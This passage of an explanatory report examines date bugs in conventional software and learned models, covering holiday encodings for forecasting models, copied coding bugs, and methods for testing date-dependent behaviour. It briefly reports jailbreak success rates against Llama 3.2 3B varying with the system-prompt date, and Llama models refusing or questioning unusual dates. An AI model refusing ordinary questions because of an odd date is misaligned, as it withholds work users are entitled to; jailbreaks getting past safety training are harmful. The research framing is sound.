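Without calendar features, errors were about three to four times as large on holidays as on ordinary days. The best encoding cut the holiday error by 43% to 59%, depending on the model. The choice of encoding mattered much less on ordinary days, when the gap between the best and worst was 5% to 10%, compared with 44% to 83% on holidays. Judging by the averages, the holiday figures are based on only about 12 or 13 days in each test year.

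For three of the four models, the best holiday encoding treated holidays as Sundays and replaced each combination of hour and weekday with the average of its past values. A more detailed encoding, which kept a separate average for holidays on each weekday, did worse in all four models, probably because it had too few examples. The 8,192 hours of data cover about 49 weeks, so a forecast for Christmas Day uses data that begin in mid-January and include no earlier Christmas. If Christmas falls on a Friday, the detailed encoding must rely on other holidays that fell on Fridays that year.

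More calendar information can make forecasts worse. When TiRex-2 received separate flags for every hour and weekday plus one for holidays, its holiday error rose from 2.16 to 2.26. Another encoding had one feature for the weekday pattern and one for the holiday pattern. On a holiday in a traffic data set, the two features nearly cancelled each other out, and the model predicted too many vehicles.

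TabPFN-TS-3 was the only model that improved on ordinary days with every encoding, by up to 12%. If it still uses the formula that gives Sunday and Monday the same pair, that could partly explain the improvement, but this is a guess.

Older models built for a single task gained even more from holiday features. Kreusel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ziel that compared 31 ways of handling holidays in German electricity data. Including holidays cut the error by more than 80% on holidays and by about 10% on ordinary days. Dividing holidays into finer groups did not consistently help.

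The encoding can also change which model appears better. Without calendar features, the error over all days was 0.78 for TiRex-2 and 0.84 for TabPFN-TS-3. With sine and cosine pairs and a holiday flag, TiRex-2 stayed at 0.78 and TabPFN-TS-3 improved to 0.76. A benchmark that gives every model the same date features may therefore partly measure how well those features suit each model.

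## Whether the old date bugs reappear in learned models

An old date bug can affect a learned model's output through ordinary code around the model, such as the program that prepares its data, or because the model learned the error from its training text and code. A model may also have limits of its own, set by what its training data cover rather than by the largest number a format can hold. There is strong evidence for bugs in the surrounding code, but little evidence that models learn them from training data. Most of the evidence is against anything like an overflow inside a language model.

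### Bugs in the code around the model

Conventional code handles most dates before a learned model receives them, and neither better training nor a different model can restore what that code has lost. If a conversion has rounded two payments a minute apart to the same timestamp, a fraud detector cannot determine which came first. Anyone who inspects the model's input can find bugs like this, because the date is already wrong there.

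The scheduler that starts a training job can also fail when the clocks change. Suppose a shop in New York retrains its sales model every night at 1:30 a.m. On 1 November 2026 that time occurs twice, so a scheduler that goes only by the local clock may start two runs. A job set for 2:30 a.m. may not run at all on 8 March, when the clocks skip that hour.

Chat templates and test programs can also supply an old date. *The Date You Didn't Set* found prompts dated 26 July 2024, the template's fallback date, in logs from a 27 September test of Llama 3.2 3B on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In August 2026, OpenAI's simple-evals, a set of test programs, still wrote 1 April 2024 into two of its prompts. These errors probably did little harm, since changing the date within 2024–2026 usually moved a score by only about two points.

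If a computer's clock is wrong, a template that reads it can supply a much older date, such as 1 January 1970 or 1 January 2000.

### Habits learned from old code

Models that write code learn from public repositories, which keep the buggy versions of files alongside the corrected ones. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeat those bugs. They took 546 faults that developers had fixed in open-source Java projects, gave seven models the code before each faulty line, and had the models continue it. They then compared the first line each model wrote with the buggy and corrected versions.

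GPT-4o wrote exact copies of the corrected line 151 times and of the buggy line 152 times. Including near matches, it produced 184 buggy lines, so 83% of its bugs were exact copies of old ones. The share was lower for the other six models, down to 15% for Gemma 7B. The paper gives an average of 44%, but the seven rates in its table average 37%. When lines were chosen by a vote among the models, about half of those that resembled either version were still closer to the buggy one.

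These rates apply to lines that a person had already got wrong, so they are not bug rates for everyday use. The researchers also judged each line by how closely it resembled the two versions, without running it. Most importantly, the faults were Java bugs of all kinds, so the study does not measure how often models copy date bugs.

The evidence on date bugs in particular consists of a few examples. Willison reports in *It's Time For A Change* that Python 3.12 deprecated two common functions, `utcnow` and `utcfromtimestamp`, which means programmers should stop using them. Both return a time with no time zone attached. At noon UTC in winter, `utcnow()` returns 12:00 on a computer in New York. If the program then converts this time to a Unix count, Python treats 12:00 as New York time and gives a result five hours too late. The same code works on a server set to UTC, so a test there would pass.

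Older advice still recommends functions such as `utcfromtimestamp`, and some of it ends up in training material. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), which describes a way to generate training examples, includes a sample answer that uses this function to convert a timestamp. The answer also gives the version with a time zone, so a model could learn either. No published study appears to measure which one models choose.

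The one recorded case involving two-digit years is more encouraging. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of how coding models handle incomplete instructions, quotes Qwen3 Coder working on a program with a fixed cutoff of 70 for such years. The model wrote that the cutoff was arbitrary and that many systems use a 50-year sliding window, which moves forward every year and so has no fixed date of failure. However, it relied mostly on recalled internet standards and examined little of the program itself.

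There also appear to be no published rates of 32-bit timestamps or faulty leap-year tests in model-written code. Guo and colleagues' method would miss many of these bugs because it relies on bugs that somebody has fixed. A test that makes every fourth year a leap year is correct from 1901 to 2099, so most programs that contain it have never failed because of it, and nobody has had a reason to correct them. When a model is trained on those programs, its training data includes the short rule in code that works.

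Even general figures on bugs in model-written code are recent. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one earlier study in which code from Codex, an early OpenAI model, contained common mistakes also found in human code, and another that found ten bug patterns unlike those in human code. As far as its authors know, no earlier study had examined how many bugs in repositories are likely to come from models.

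Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, an error that Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* traces to Lotus 1-2-3. Checking whether learned models repeat the error would be a good test for a learned fault, but again nobody seems to have done it. A model asked directly whether 1900 was a leap year will probably answer correctly, because explanations of the leap-year rule often use 1900 as their example of an exception.

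Code that reads spreadsheets is harder to get right, because a model has to allow for Excel's false leap day when it converts a spreadsheet but ignore it when it answers a question about the calendar. Excel's day 1 is 1 January 1900, so the natural starting point for converting its day numbers is 31 December 1899. Programs usually count from 30 December instead, which makes up for the false leap day and gives the right result for every date from March 1900 onwards. If a model changed the starting point to 31 December, all those dates would be a day late.

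### Limits set by training coverage

A model can also fail on a date because its training data contained too little about that date, even if it copied no one's mistake. The published error that looks most like an overflow is "Heisei 37", because the Heisei era ended in its 31st year. Sasaki and colleagues found that these out-of-range years were especially common when a calculation crossed from Heisei into Reiwa, the newest era.

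This error only partly resembles an overflow. A counter overflows because it can't go past its largest number, whereas these models kept counting past the era's last year. More storage, which would fix an overflow, would not help them, though more text about Reiwa might.

Coverage can also affect which calendar a model uses. Sasaki and colleagues showed models three examples with Japanese years, then asked for a person's birth year. The Japanese models sometimes still answered with a Gregorian year, particularly for recent eras. They had no difficulty representing Japanese years but favoured Gregorian ones.

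The model that Holtermann and colleagues examined often seems to have used a wrong time zone offset even when it could state the right one. Such errors resemble those of a program with an old time zone database, but a database that contains the right offset returns it every time.

### Looking for an overflow inside a language model

If a language model had its own version of the 2038 problem, it should work up to some date and fail on later ones, and other models that used the same date format should fail at the same point. The date 1 January 1970, which is zero in Unix time, might also cause unusual behaviour.

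The way learned models receive dates gives little reason to expect the old date bugs to reappear. In Llama's date line, for example, every four-digit year from 0001 to 9999 takes up two tokens, so none is too large for its storage.

*The Date You Didn't Set* partly tests whether the old date bugs reappear in learned models by putting 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000 into the system prompt for all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy changed by −6.2 to +5.2 points, much as it did with random dates.

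The 1970 date stood out in a safety test of Llama 3.2 3B, but the model's general tendency to refuse under mid-twentieth-century dates explains this better than a reaction to the Unix epoch. The researchers reran 786 jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, that had worked under a date in April 2026. With 1 January 1970 in the system prompt, 45% still worked, compared with 52–58% under four random distant dates and 68–85% under dates from 2024 to 2026. Only 34% worked under a date in September 1963, which has no special meaning in Unix time.

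The researchers also kept the day at 14 July and changed only the year. They tried about 52 of the 9,999 possible years, including every hundredth year from 1000 to 3000, every tenth from 1900 to 2010, every year from 2015 to 2030, and 0001, 0500, 5000 and 9999. They ran the test on the two Llama models, using two benchmarks for each.

For Llama 3.1 8B, no year changed the score on MMLU or GSM8K by more than 5.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A different day in the same year could have a much larger effect, however:

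| Model and test | Damaging date | Points lost | Result on 14 July of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 36.5 | 1.0 gained |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 28.1 | No change |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 1 July 1963 | 19.8 | 5.2 lost |

An overflow would not spare 14 July 3846 after the model had failed on 17 January.

Llama 3.2 3B came closer to having a boundary. On IFEval, it lost between 5 and 21 points with dates from 1800 to 1990 and recovered by 2000. With dates further in the past or future, it lost at most 8.3 points. A storage limit would not produce a band of poor results with better results on both sides. Dates in that band look like ordinary modern dates but come before nearly all use of chatbots, which may be why the model produced objections to them.

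The sweep skipped 2031 to 2099, so it would have missed a fault confined to 2038, although it should have detected one that continued until 2100. It also included no 29 February or 31 December. In a separate search, gpt-oss did worst on IFEval with the date set to 31 December 2016, the 366th day of a leap year. The resemblance to the Zune fault is probably a coincidence. The loss was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and most of the newly wrong responses never reached a final answer.

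None of these tests required the models to calculate with the date. A model trained on many descriptions of the 2038 bug might still give "13 December 1901" as the date one second after 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. Nobody seems to have published a test of that either.

### How the failures differ

Anyone who knows the size of a storage format can calculate when it will overflow. Failures in some forecasting models are nearly as predictable, because you can check where a tree's last split lies or which weeks never occur in the training data. A language model's training cutoff shows roughly where its knowledge ends, but not which dates in a prompt will cause trouble. The researchers found one such date, 17 January 3846, only by searching millions of date strings.

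Programmers can also choose how clearly a conventional program signals a failure. *ev-flow* (2026), a program that generates artificial data on electric car charging, stops with an error when someone enters a skipped or repeated clock time. Its documentation calls timestamps "a notorious source of silent bugs". But it converts 29 February to 1 March because its artificial year has no leap day.

Language models rarely give such a clear signal. Impossible dates such as 30 February changed Granite's next-word probabilities more than any real date from 2024 to 2026 did. The model had evidently responded to something unusual in the date, but it gave no error message, and its accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the impossible dates the researchers scored.

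The Llama models' refusals are easier to notice. Whenever a date lowered a Llama model's score by at least 10 points, the model refused or questioned the date in 11% to 52% of its responses. When the date barely affected the score, that share was at most 2% on MMLU and GSM8K and 9% on IFEval. A company could watch for a sudden rise in refusals, but that would not catch a confident wrong answer. For this reason, *When 1+1 ≠ 2* warns against leaving court deadlines or medication schedules to an unsupervised model.

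Conventional date bugs often affect many systems at the same time, because those systems share both code and a clock. For example, Microsoft's mail servers all reached their faulty version number at the start of 2022. The system-prompt dates that cause problems differ from one language model to another, so they are less likely to cause widespread failure, although everyone who uses the same hosted model is exposed to the same faults.

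Models from different companies can also share an error if they learned from similar text. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT and Claude all began by denying that 2027 was next year. Futurism found posts showing that Google's answer had been wrong for well over a week, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Throws Shade on Google's Gemini* reported similar problems with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. This is the closest language models have come to a Y2K-style failure, because the correct answer changed everywhere at New Year while the text the models had learned from stayed the same. But these were individual reports, and at least one Google model answered correctly.

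A date fault in conventional software can take longer to repair than one in a learned model, but the repair can cover more cases. DEC's programmers spent tens of person-years on the 1975 date limit, while Google corrected a wrong answer about the current year within about two days of Android Authority's report in May 2025. A programmer can correct a leap-year test and show that it now works for every year. Google's correction dealt with only one question, and a closely related one failed in January 2026.

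Changing the prompt is quicker than retraining, but it may require telling the model something false. Llama 3.2 3B recovered most of the accuracy it had lost under two old dates when researchers told it that its training data ended in 1900.

### One problem or two

The best reason to treat these failures as one problem is that they can look identical from outside. A forecasting program that treats every fourth year as a leap year and a model that has learned the same rule from sales records would both go wrong in 2100. In both cases, somebody relied on a pattern that held for every date tested and did not check whether it held for other dates. Finding out which dates the system was built for and testing it on dates outside that range would help in either case.

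Finding all the date faults is harder in a language model than in older software. Before 2000, a company could list the places where it stored a year as two digits and repair them one by one, but a language model has no such list. Its accuracy can fall sharply on one day and be normal on another day of the same year, and even on a bad date it still answers many questions correctly. Learning why one model fails on a date also helps little in finding the next model's faults.

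The differences between language models and older software matter more than the similarity, and anyone looking for a hidden 2038 bug in a language model is probably looking for the wrong thing. Forecasting and tabular models are much more like the older software. Someone chose the storage format for their date columns, and its limits can often be worked out before any data arrive.

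## Testing conventional software for date faults

A tester who knows how a program stores dates can calculate which dates will overflow and test them early. But most of the date bugs that developers fix are more ordinary. In *It's About Time* (2025), Tiwari, Vandervelde and colleagues studied 151 date and time bugs and their fixes from open-source Python projects on GitHub. Time zone mistakes were the most common cause. Most of the bugs involved constructing a date or time value wrongly, often because the programmer had misunderstood a library's defaults or its behaviour in unusual cases. Python's `utcnow` makes this kind of mistake easy because it returns a time without a time zone. Most of the bugs lay within a single function and could be fixed by changing a few lines.

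A collection of fixed bugs includes only bugs that somebody noticed. A time zone mistake may show up as soon as someone in another country uses the program, whereas a leap-day mistake can show up on only one day in four years. The study is therefore a good guide to the bugs developers run into, but it probably understates how many faults remain unnoticed because the dates that trigger them haven't arrived.

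### Why leap-year bugs survive

Johnson-Pint wrote *On the Life Cycle of a Leap Year Bug* when part of his job at Microsoft was looking for such bugs. He explains that an ordinary bug gets through testing, reaches users, causes one of them trouble and gets fixed, all within days, weeks or at most a few months.

A leap-year bug also gets through testing unless someone happens to test on 29 February, and then nothing goes wrong for years. Meanwhile, other teams copy the code or build products that depend on it. The original programmer changes jobs, and nobody suspects the code because it has always worked. On the leap day, several services may fail at once, with nobody around who understands them. Or the services may keep running, but the month's figures are a day off and no one knows why. If the program doesn't use the faulty code that day, the bug survives for another four years and people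 trust the code even more.

A date fault that recurs every year can go unfixed even after a user reports it. In The Daily WTF's *A Date Next Month*, an experienced user told developers that "things stop working right in January". The report was too vague to act on, so they did little. In January, many users complained about a date picker with choices such as "Same day next month". On 30 or 31 January, that choice has no matching date in February.

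### Testing "same day next year"

Suppose a programmer needs a function that returns the same date next year and has decided that 29 February should become 28 February. One faulty Python version, `d.replace(year=d.year + 1)`, adds 1 to the year and keeps the month and day. Another adds 365 days.

| Starting date | Correct result | Add 1 to the year | Add 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2027 | 28 February 2028 | Correct | Correct |
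| 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2028 | Correct | 29 February 2028 |
| 28 February 2028 | 28 February 2029 | Correct | 27 February 2029 |
| 29 February 2028 | 28 February 2029 | Error | Correct |
| 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2029 | Correct | Correct |

A test that starts on 29 February catches code that finds the date one year later by adding 1 to the year, but it misses the error in code that adds 365 days. Catching that error requires a starting date less than a year before a leap day, such as one between 1 March 2027 and 28 February 2028.

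If the only test uses today's date, the version that adds 1 to the year can pass for a long time. If a team wrote it on 1 March 2024 and tested it daily, it would pass 1,460 times before first failing on 29 February 2028. If a team wrote it on 1 March 2028 and tested it only on weekdays, it would not fail until 2036, because 29 February 2032 is a Sunday.

A date test should contain the expected date, written out by hand. If the test calculates that date by adding 365 days, a function that does the same will always pass, even when its result is wrong.

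### Values on each side of a boundary

The table is an example of boundary-value testing, in which the tester picks inputs just before, on and just after a limit and compares each result with a known answer. Microsoft's *Is your code ready for the leap year* (2016) recommends watching 28 February to 1 March and 30 December to 1 January, since 31 December is day 366 in a leap year. Time zones widen these windows. Most cloud software runs on UTC, so its leap day begins when it is 4 p.m. on 28 February on the US Pacific coast.

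A book excerpt on Leanpub advises testing storage limits with dates before 1970 and after the 2038 limit. For the older 32-bit Unix count of seconds, the closest test times on either side of the 2038 limit are 03:14:07 and 03:14:08 UTC on 19 January. If a program calculates future dates, the tester has to work back from the limit to choose inputs, such as 20-year loans that start on each side of 19 January 2018.

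An example from Microsoft shows why testing one or two dates is not enough. A sales report should cover the past year, but subtracting 365 days from the end date goes wrong around leap years. The programmer therefore subtracts 366 days if the end date is in a leap year and 365 otherwise. This works for 31 December 2016, but for 1 January 2016 it gives 31 December 2014, a day too early, because the past year included no 29 February. A library function that subtracts one calendar year avoids the problem.

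Counting the lines that tests have run doesn't reveal such gaps. *Back to Basics* uses the loop that froze the Zune music player on day 366 to show that full coverage means only that each line ran, not that it ran correctly. Microsoft's guide says the leap-year part of that loop was clearly never tested. But the loop worked through the years one at a time, so a test with almost any date in 2007 would have run the leap-year lines without exposing the bug.

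Boundary tests take little effort and are easy to understand, but they cover only the boundaries testers think of. For example, few testers would have tried a database time limit of a billion seconds on 13 May 2006.

### Replacing the clock

Much date code reads the current time from the computer's clock, so a tester can't just pass it 29 February. The usual solution is a fake clock. Microsoft recommends that a program get the time only through a small replaceable component, which reads the real clock in normal use and returns a fixed time in tests. DZone's *Mocking the java.time API for Better Testability* lists four ways to do this in Java, but recommends passing the time to each function as an input where possible. The function that finds the same day next year already takes its date as an input, so its tests need no fake clock.

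A fake clock fails when some of the code reads the real clock instead. *Python: time-machine 3.3.0 lets your tests time-travel even faster* (2026) describes how this happened to a popular testing library. The library replaced Python's `time.time()`, which also controlled `date.today()` because `date.today()` called `time.time()`. Python 3.15 made `date.today()` faster by having it read the system clock directly, so it began returning the real date during tests. Version 3.3.0 of the library replaces `date.today()` too.

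With a fault like this, a test meant for 29 February can run on an ordinary date and still pass. A simple precaution is to check at the start of the test that the program is using the intended date. Changing the computer's time zone also helps, because a machine set to UTC hides mistakes such as the one with `utcnow`.

*Running your code in the future* relays a simpler suggestion: run the whole test suite every day as if it were 90 days later. Developers don't have to guess which dates will cause faults, and they get three months' warning of a failure. A fault triggered by 29 February 2028 would show up on 1 December 2027. The tests would fail only on that day, so a developer who reran them on 2 December would see them pass and might dismiss the failure as random.

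### Moving a live system's clock

Microsoft generally advises against testing for leap-year faults by setting the clock forward on a real system. Doing so seems more thorough because it tests everything at once, but it can cause failures that have nothing to do with leap years.

Moving a server's clock forward to test a date can break secure connections, which depend on certificates with expiry dates. If a tester sets the clock to 29 February 2028, a certificate valid until June 2027 appears to have expired. The server refuses the connection, and the program may never reach the code the tester wanted to check. Logins can also fail, because Kerberos, which many company networks use to verify identities, by default allows a difference of only five minutes between two computers' clocks.

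Such a test can therefore report false faults and miss real ones. Even if everything keeps running, somebody has to check every report and screen for totals that are a day short. A separate copy of the system, with its own certificates and login server, avoids some of these problems but costs more to set up.

### Properties that should always hold

In property-based testing, the programmer writes a rule that every correct result must satisfy, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. Wickström (2019), in *Time Travelling and Fixing Bugs with Property-Based Testing*, says that finding useful rules is a challenge of the method. For a function that returns the same day next year, one rule is that the result must have the same month and day as the input, unless the input is 29 February. Code that simply adds 365 days breaks this rule for any date from 1 March 2027 to 28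 February 2028. The same code would always pass a weaker rule that the two dates must be 365 or 366 days apart. A rule can also compare two results, for example by requiring that a later input never gives an earlier result. This is called a metamorphic test.

Under the best-known rule for dates, the round trip, a program that turns a date into text and reads the text back must get the original date. The search engine Elasticsearch relied on this rule to return long results in pages. Each page came with a readable key marking where it ended, and the user's program sent the key back to get the next page. Some users kept getting the same page. One of them had chosen the date format `YYYY-MM-dd`, which uses the ISO week's year. Java could print dates in this format but read every one back as 1 January.

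Elastic made the engine reject any query whose key failed the round trip and added tests with random dates and time zones. The tests passed for a few weeks, then one failed, but only on some computers. It had picked Macquarie Island, and some of the computers had a newer time zone database in which the island changes its clocks. The fault was in Java. When clocks went back, Java converted an exact count of seconds to a local time without a UTC offset, then chose the earlier of the two moments with that local time. Java's developers fixed the fault two weeks after Elastic reported it.

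*The mysteries of BCL time zone data* (2014) reports a similar surprise. The maintainer of Noda Time, a date library for Microsoft's .NET platform, installed a new release of the time zone database and ran the library's tests. The tests that failed were for the time zone data supplied by .NET, and the maintainer then found two bugs in .NET's own code. In both cases a test began to fail although nobody had changed the code it covered, so it makes sense to rerun date tests whenever the time zone data change.

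A round-trip test, which writes a date and reads it back, can't detect mistakes that cancel out. For example, a program that swaps the day and month both when writing and when reading gets the original date back.

Random inputs also miss rare dates. Some functions in a Haskell library on Hackage behave differently when the minute is zero, according to a comment in its test code. With 100 random times, the chance that none has a zero minute is (59/60)¹⁰⁰, or 18.6%, so the developers raised the number to 1,000. That is still too few for leap days. If one date in 1,461 is a 29 February, 1,000 random dates have about an even chance of including none, and a 99% chance of at least one requires about 6,700. Testing is more efficient if the tool picks dates near known boundaries much more often than others.

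### Fuzzing

A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of random or altered inputs, usually to make it crash or hang. *Exercise: Finding Bugs with Atheris in Python*, from a university course, warns students that a simple fuzzer will spend much of its time on strings that are obviously not dates. It then asks them to write a fuzzer that generates structured dates and checks a rule about the result, which is close to property-based testing.

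In the exercise's outline, the simple fuzzer ignores Python's `ValueError` because invalid dates should raise it. However, `d.replace(year=d.year + 1)` raises the same error when `d` is 29 February, a valid date. A fuzzer that ignored the error throughout would trigger this bug but not report it. It should ignore the error only while reading the input.

Developers may also leave important dates out of their tests. In 2019 a contributor to Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, proposed *tests: Add fuzzing harness for ISO-8601 related functions* (2019), which turns a random time into text and reads it back. MarcoFalke (2021), in *fuzz: Limit ParseISO8601DateTime fuzzing to 32-bit*, then restricted the test to times that fit in 32 bits, which run out in 2038, hoping to clear a reported failure. The stated reason was that 2038 was more than ten years away and the outside library that reads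 the dates would be out of use by then. This was a sensible way to save effort if the library does go out of use in time, though programmers in the 1960s expected the same of their two-digit years.

### Reading the code without running it

Static analysis looks for faults in source code, so its results don't depend on the day it is run. In 2016 Microsoft knew of no tool that could find leap-year bugs this way, and warned that text searches would find only some of them. Tiwari and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding that static tools could find common kinds of high-impact date bugs and that other tools could perhaps fix them automatically, since the repairs are small.

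*Python datetime pitfalls* discusses DateType, a library that lets type checkers distinguish times with a time zone from times without one. A type checker is a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data. With DateType, it can report an error if a programmer passes the result of `utcnow`, which has no time zone, to code that needs one. It can't detect that a particular date doesn't exist, because 28 and 29 February have the same type.

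### Repairing timestamp comparisons

*Automatic Repair of Timestamp Comparisons*, by Liva, Khan and colleagues, describes a tool that finds one kind of fault in Java programs and rewrites the code. The tool first works out which variables hold a moment in time and which hold a length of time. For example, subtracting one moment from another gives a length, and adding a length to a moment gives another moment. The tool then looks for places where the program compares two moments to see which is later.

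One such fault was in Alluxio, a data storage program. A function added the caller's maximum waiting time to the current time and stopped waiting once the clock passed the total. If the total overflowed, it became negative, and the function stopped waiting immediately. The tool replaces a comparison such as x < y with x − y < 0, which is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic but not in computer arithmetic, where numbers can overflow.

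With 8-bit numbers, which run from −128 to 127, the calculation goes like this:

1. The program adds 126 and 7. The answer should be 133, but it overflows to −123. (The paper prints −122.)
2. It asks whether −123 < 9 and gets yes, although 133 is greater than 9.
3. The repaired version calculates −123 − 9 = −132, which overflows in the other direction to 124.
4. It asks whether 124 < 0 and correctly gets no.

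The second overflow cancels the first only if the two times are close enough together. If a program uses the lowest possible number to mean "long ago", the repaired comparison with the present gives the wrong result, although the original comparison gave the right one.

The researchers ran the tool on 20 open-source projects with about 9.6 million lines of code. In under 12 hours, it proposed 246 repairs in 15 of the projects. All the projects' existing tests still passed after each repair, which suggests that the repairs did no obvious harm. This is weaker evidence that the repairs worked, because the tests covered only 52% of the code on average and had also passed with the faults in place.

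The researchers and an outside developer read the code and found that 41 of the 246 repairs were unnecessary because the programmers had already guarded against overflow, which leaves 205, or 83%. Some of these may never matter, because Java usually counts milliseconds in 64 bits and only an enormous waiting time would overflow. But people enter enormous numbers to mean "never", as the AOLserver users did.

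The tool handles only comparisons of which time is later, so it would not catch a missing leap day or a wrong time zone. The researchers submitted repairs to three projects, and all three accepted them. But developers of Kafka, a system for passing data between programs, found the rewritten comparison hard to read and planned to replace it later with code that avoids the overflowing sum.

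## Testing learned models for date-dependent behaviour

A tester cannot find a missing leap-year rule by reading a language model's code, because the code contains no such rules. Testing boundary values still works for forecasting and tabular models, whose training data and date columns have known limits. In language models, testing the obvious boundary values has found little. The date 17 January 3846 halved Llama 3.1 8B's score on general knowledge questions, but neither the 1970 and 2000 dates nor the tests of different years in *The Date You Didn't Set* pointed to it.

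Testing random dates is also a poor way to find rare faults. If one date in 1,000 triggered a fault, eight random dates would have less than a 1% chance of including one, and a tester would need about 3,000 dates for a 95% chance. Tests of language models therefore rely more on comparing a model's answers with each other, either across many dates or on pairs of questions whose answers must agree.

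### The date sweep

A date sweep repeats the same questions and changes only the date in the prompt:

1. Choose questions whose right answers do not depend on the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked their multiple-choice questions for this.
2. Fix the model version, the wording, the way the model picks each token, the batch size and the software versions.
3. Write the date as the model's own template does, and save the complete prompt.
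4. Run a baseline date twice to see whether the answers repeat exactly.
5. Run the other dates and save every answer as well as the score.
6. Compare each answer with the baseline answer to the same question.

Testing a model on all 198 questions of GPQA, an advanced science test, once for every day of 2024 requires 72,468 answers.

### Churn and the exact McNemar test

Suppose that moving from the baseline to another date turns b right answers wrong and c wrong answers right, out of n questions. Then

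churn = (b + c) / n

loss in score = (b − c) / n

For Llama 3.1 8B with the date set in 3846, b was 36, c was 1 and n was 96. The churn, (b + c)/n, was 37/96, or 38.5%. The score fell by (b − c)/n, which was 35/96, or 36.5 percentage points.

The model always chose the most probable token and nothing else in the set-up changed, so the date certainly caused these changes. What remains uncertain is whether the loss would carry over to other questions of the same kind. The exact McNemar test ignores the 59 questions that stayed right or stayed wrong. If the date did no harm on average, each of the other 37 would be as likely to change in one direction as the other, like a coin toss:

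1. There are 2³⁷, or 137,438,953,472, equally likely sequences of 37 tosses.
2. One sequence contains no gains and 37 contain exactly one, so 38 are at least as lopsided as the real result.
3. Another 38 are equally lopsided in the other direction, which makes 76.
4. The probability is 76 / 2³⁷, or about 1 in 1.8 billion.

High churn can occur without a clear loss. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the same model lost 16 answers and gained eight under the date 17 May 1620. That is a churn of 25% and a loss of 8.3 points, but the significance test gives a probability of 0.15, so chance could easily explain the imbalance. The 24 changes still affect anyone who relies on those answers.

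### Correcting for many dates

Researchers commonly call a result significant when the probability of getting one at least as extreme by chance is below 0.05. A tester who tries 366 harmless dates could therefore find about 18 that look harmful. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00014. On a 96-question test, a date would then count as harmful only if it turned at least 14 right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, a loss of nearly 15 points. Testing every date in a year therefore needs many more questions to detect smaller losses.

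*The Date You Didn't Set* reduced this problem by splitting its questions. It used 32 to search for a date, another 32 to choose among the dates found, and 96 new ones to measure the loss. Because the last 96 played no part in choosing the date, the paper only had to correct for the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, which set the significance threshold at 0.0021. The result for 3846 is well below that. With the date set to 31 December 2016, OpenAI's gpt-oss lost 23 correct answers on IFEval and gained eight. The p-value of 0.011 would be significant in a single test but is not after the correction.

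Of 192 comparisons between the baseline and random dates from 2024 to 2026, only two had a p-value below 0.05 before correction, and one of those was a gain.

### Repeating the same date

A tester needs a control, a repeat run on the same date, to measure how much the answers vary for other reasons. The main experiments of *The Date You Didn't Set* passed this check, but small changes to the set-up did change the answers. In a pilot with 32 saved jailbreaks, a newer version of the model library changed 10 of the responses. Raising the batch size from 1 to 4 changed 28 responses and altered whether 9 of the attacks counted as successful.

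People testing a hosted model can't control these settings, but they can run each date more than once. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, and the scores matched in all 21 pairs of runs. Matching scores are weaker evidence than matching answers, because two runs can get different questions right and still score the same, but this is unlikely to have happened every time.

A model's answers can vary even when the date stays the same, so a test for date-dependent behaviour needs to measure how much more they vary when the date changes. *The Date You Didn't Set* used 200 prompts to test when two reasoning models refused. Changing the date within 2024–2026 altered 10–14% of the outcomes. Rerunning the prompts in a different order on the baseline date altered 8–9%, so most of the variation did not require a new date.

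### Searching for the worst date

The search that found 17 January 3846 works with a model's date format. It allows any day from 01 to 31, any month and any year from 0000 to 9999, which makes 3.72 million strings. Running the model on all of them would take too long, so the program uses the model's gradient, a calculation that estimates how the output would respond to changes in the input:

1. The model answers 32 harmless prompts under the baseline date, and the program records the probabilities of the next token at each step.
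2. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how far every other date string would shift those probabilities.
3. The program runs the model on 512 of the most promising dates and moves to the one with the largest shift.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, for 50 rounds in all. When several rounds bring no improvement, it restarts from a distant date.

The quantity it maximises is

shift = Σ wₜ × KL(Pₜ under the baseline date, Pₜ under the new date)

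Pₜ is the set of probabilities for token t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. If the model gives "yes" a 90% probability and "no" 10% with the baseline date, but 50% each with the new date, the KL is about 0.37. The weight wₜ halves about every seven tokens, so the start of an answer counts most.

The format allows impossible dates because it treats the day, month and year as separate fields and does not check the combination against a calendar. About 68,000 of the 3.72 million strings are not real Gregorian dates, for example 31 February 8870. These strings are useful for testing how a model handles bad input, but a template that reads a working clock would never produce them. When the researchers studied the dates an evaluator might encounter in 2024–2026, they removed the 20 impossible ones and ranked the remaining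 1,096.

A search like this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because it runs the model on at most 25,600 dates, under 1% of the total, and may miss a worse one. It also looks for changed output, which need not be wrong. Of the dates the search found for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, the one that shifted the output most, in 1334, lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, while another, in 1342, lowered it by 28.1. Mistral's output shifted more under the dates the search found than under any of 16 random ones, without a significant loss of accuracy.

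The method needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a commercial model that they reach only through a server.

### Questions whose answers must agree

Testers often lack a reliable answer key, which is called the oracle problem in software testing. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) presents metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs, as a way around this problem. The method is well established for language models in general. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 such tests on three models, using 36 relations.

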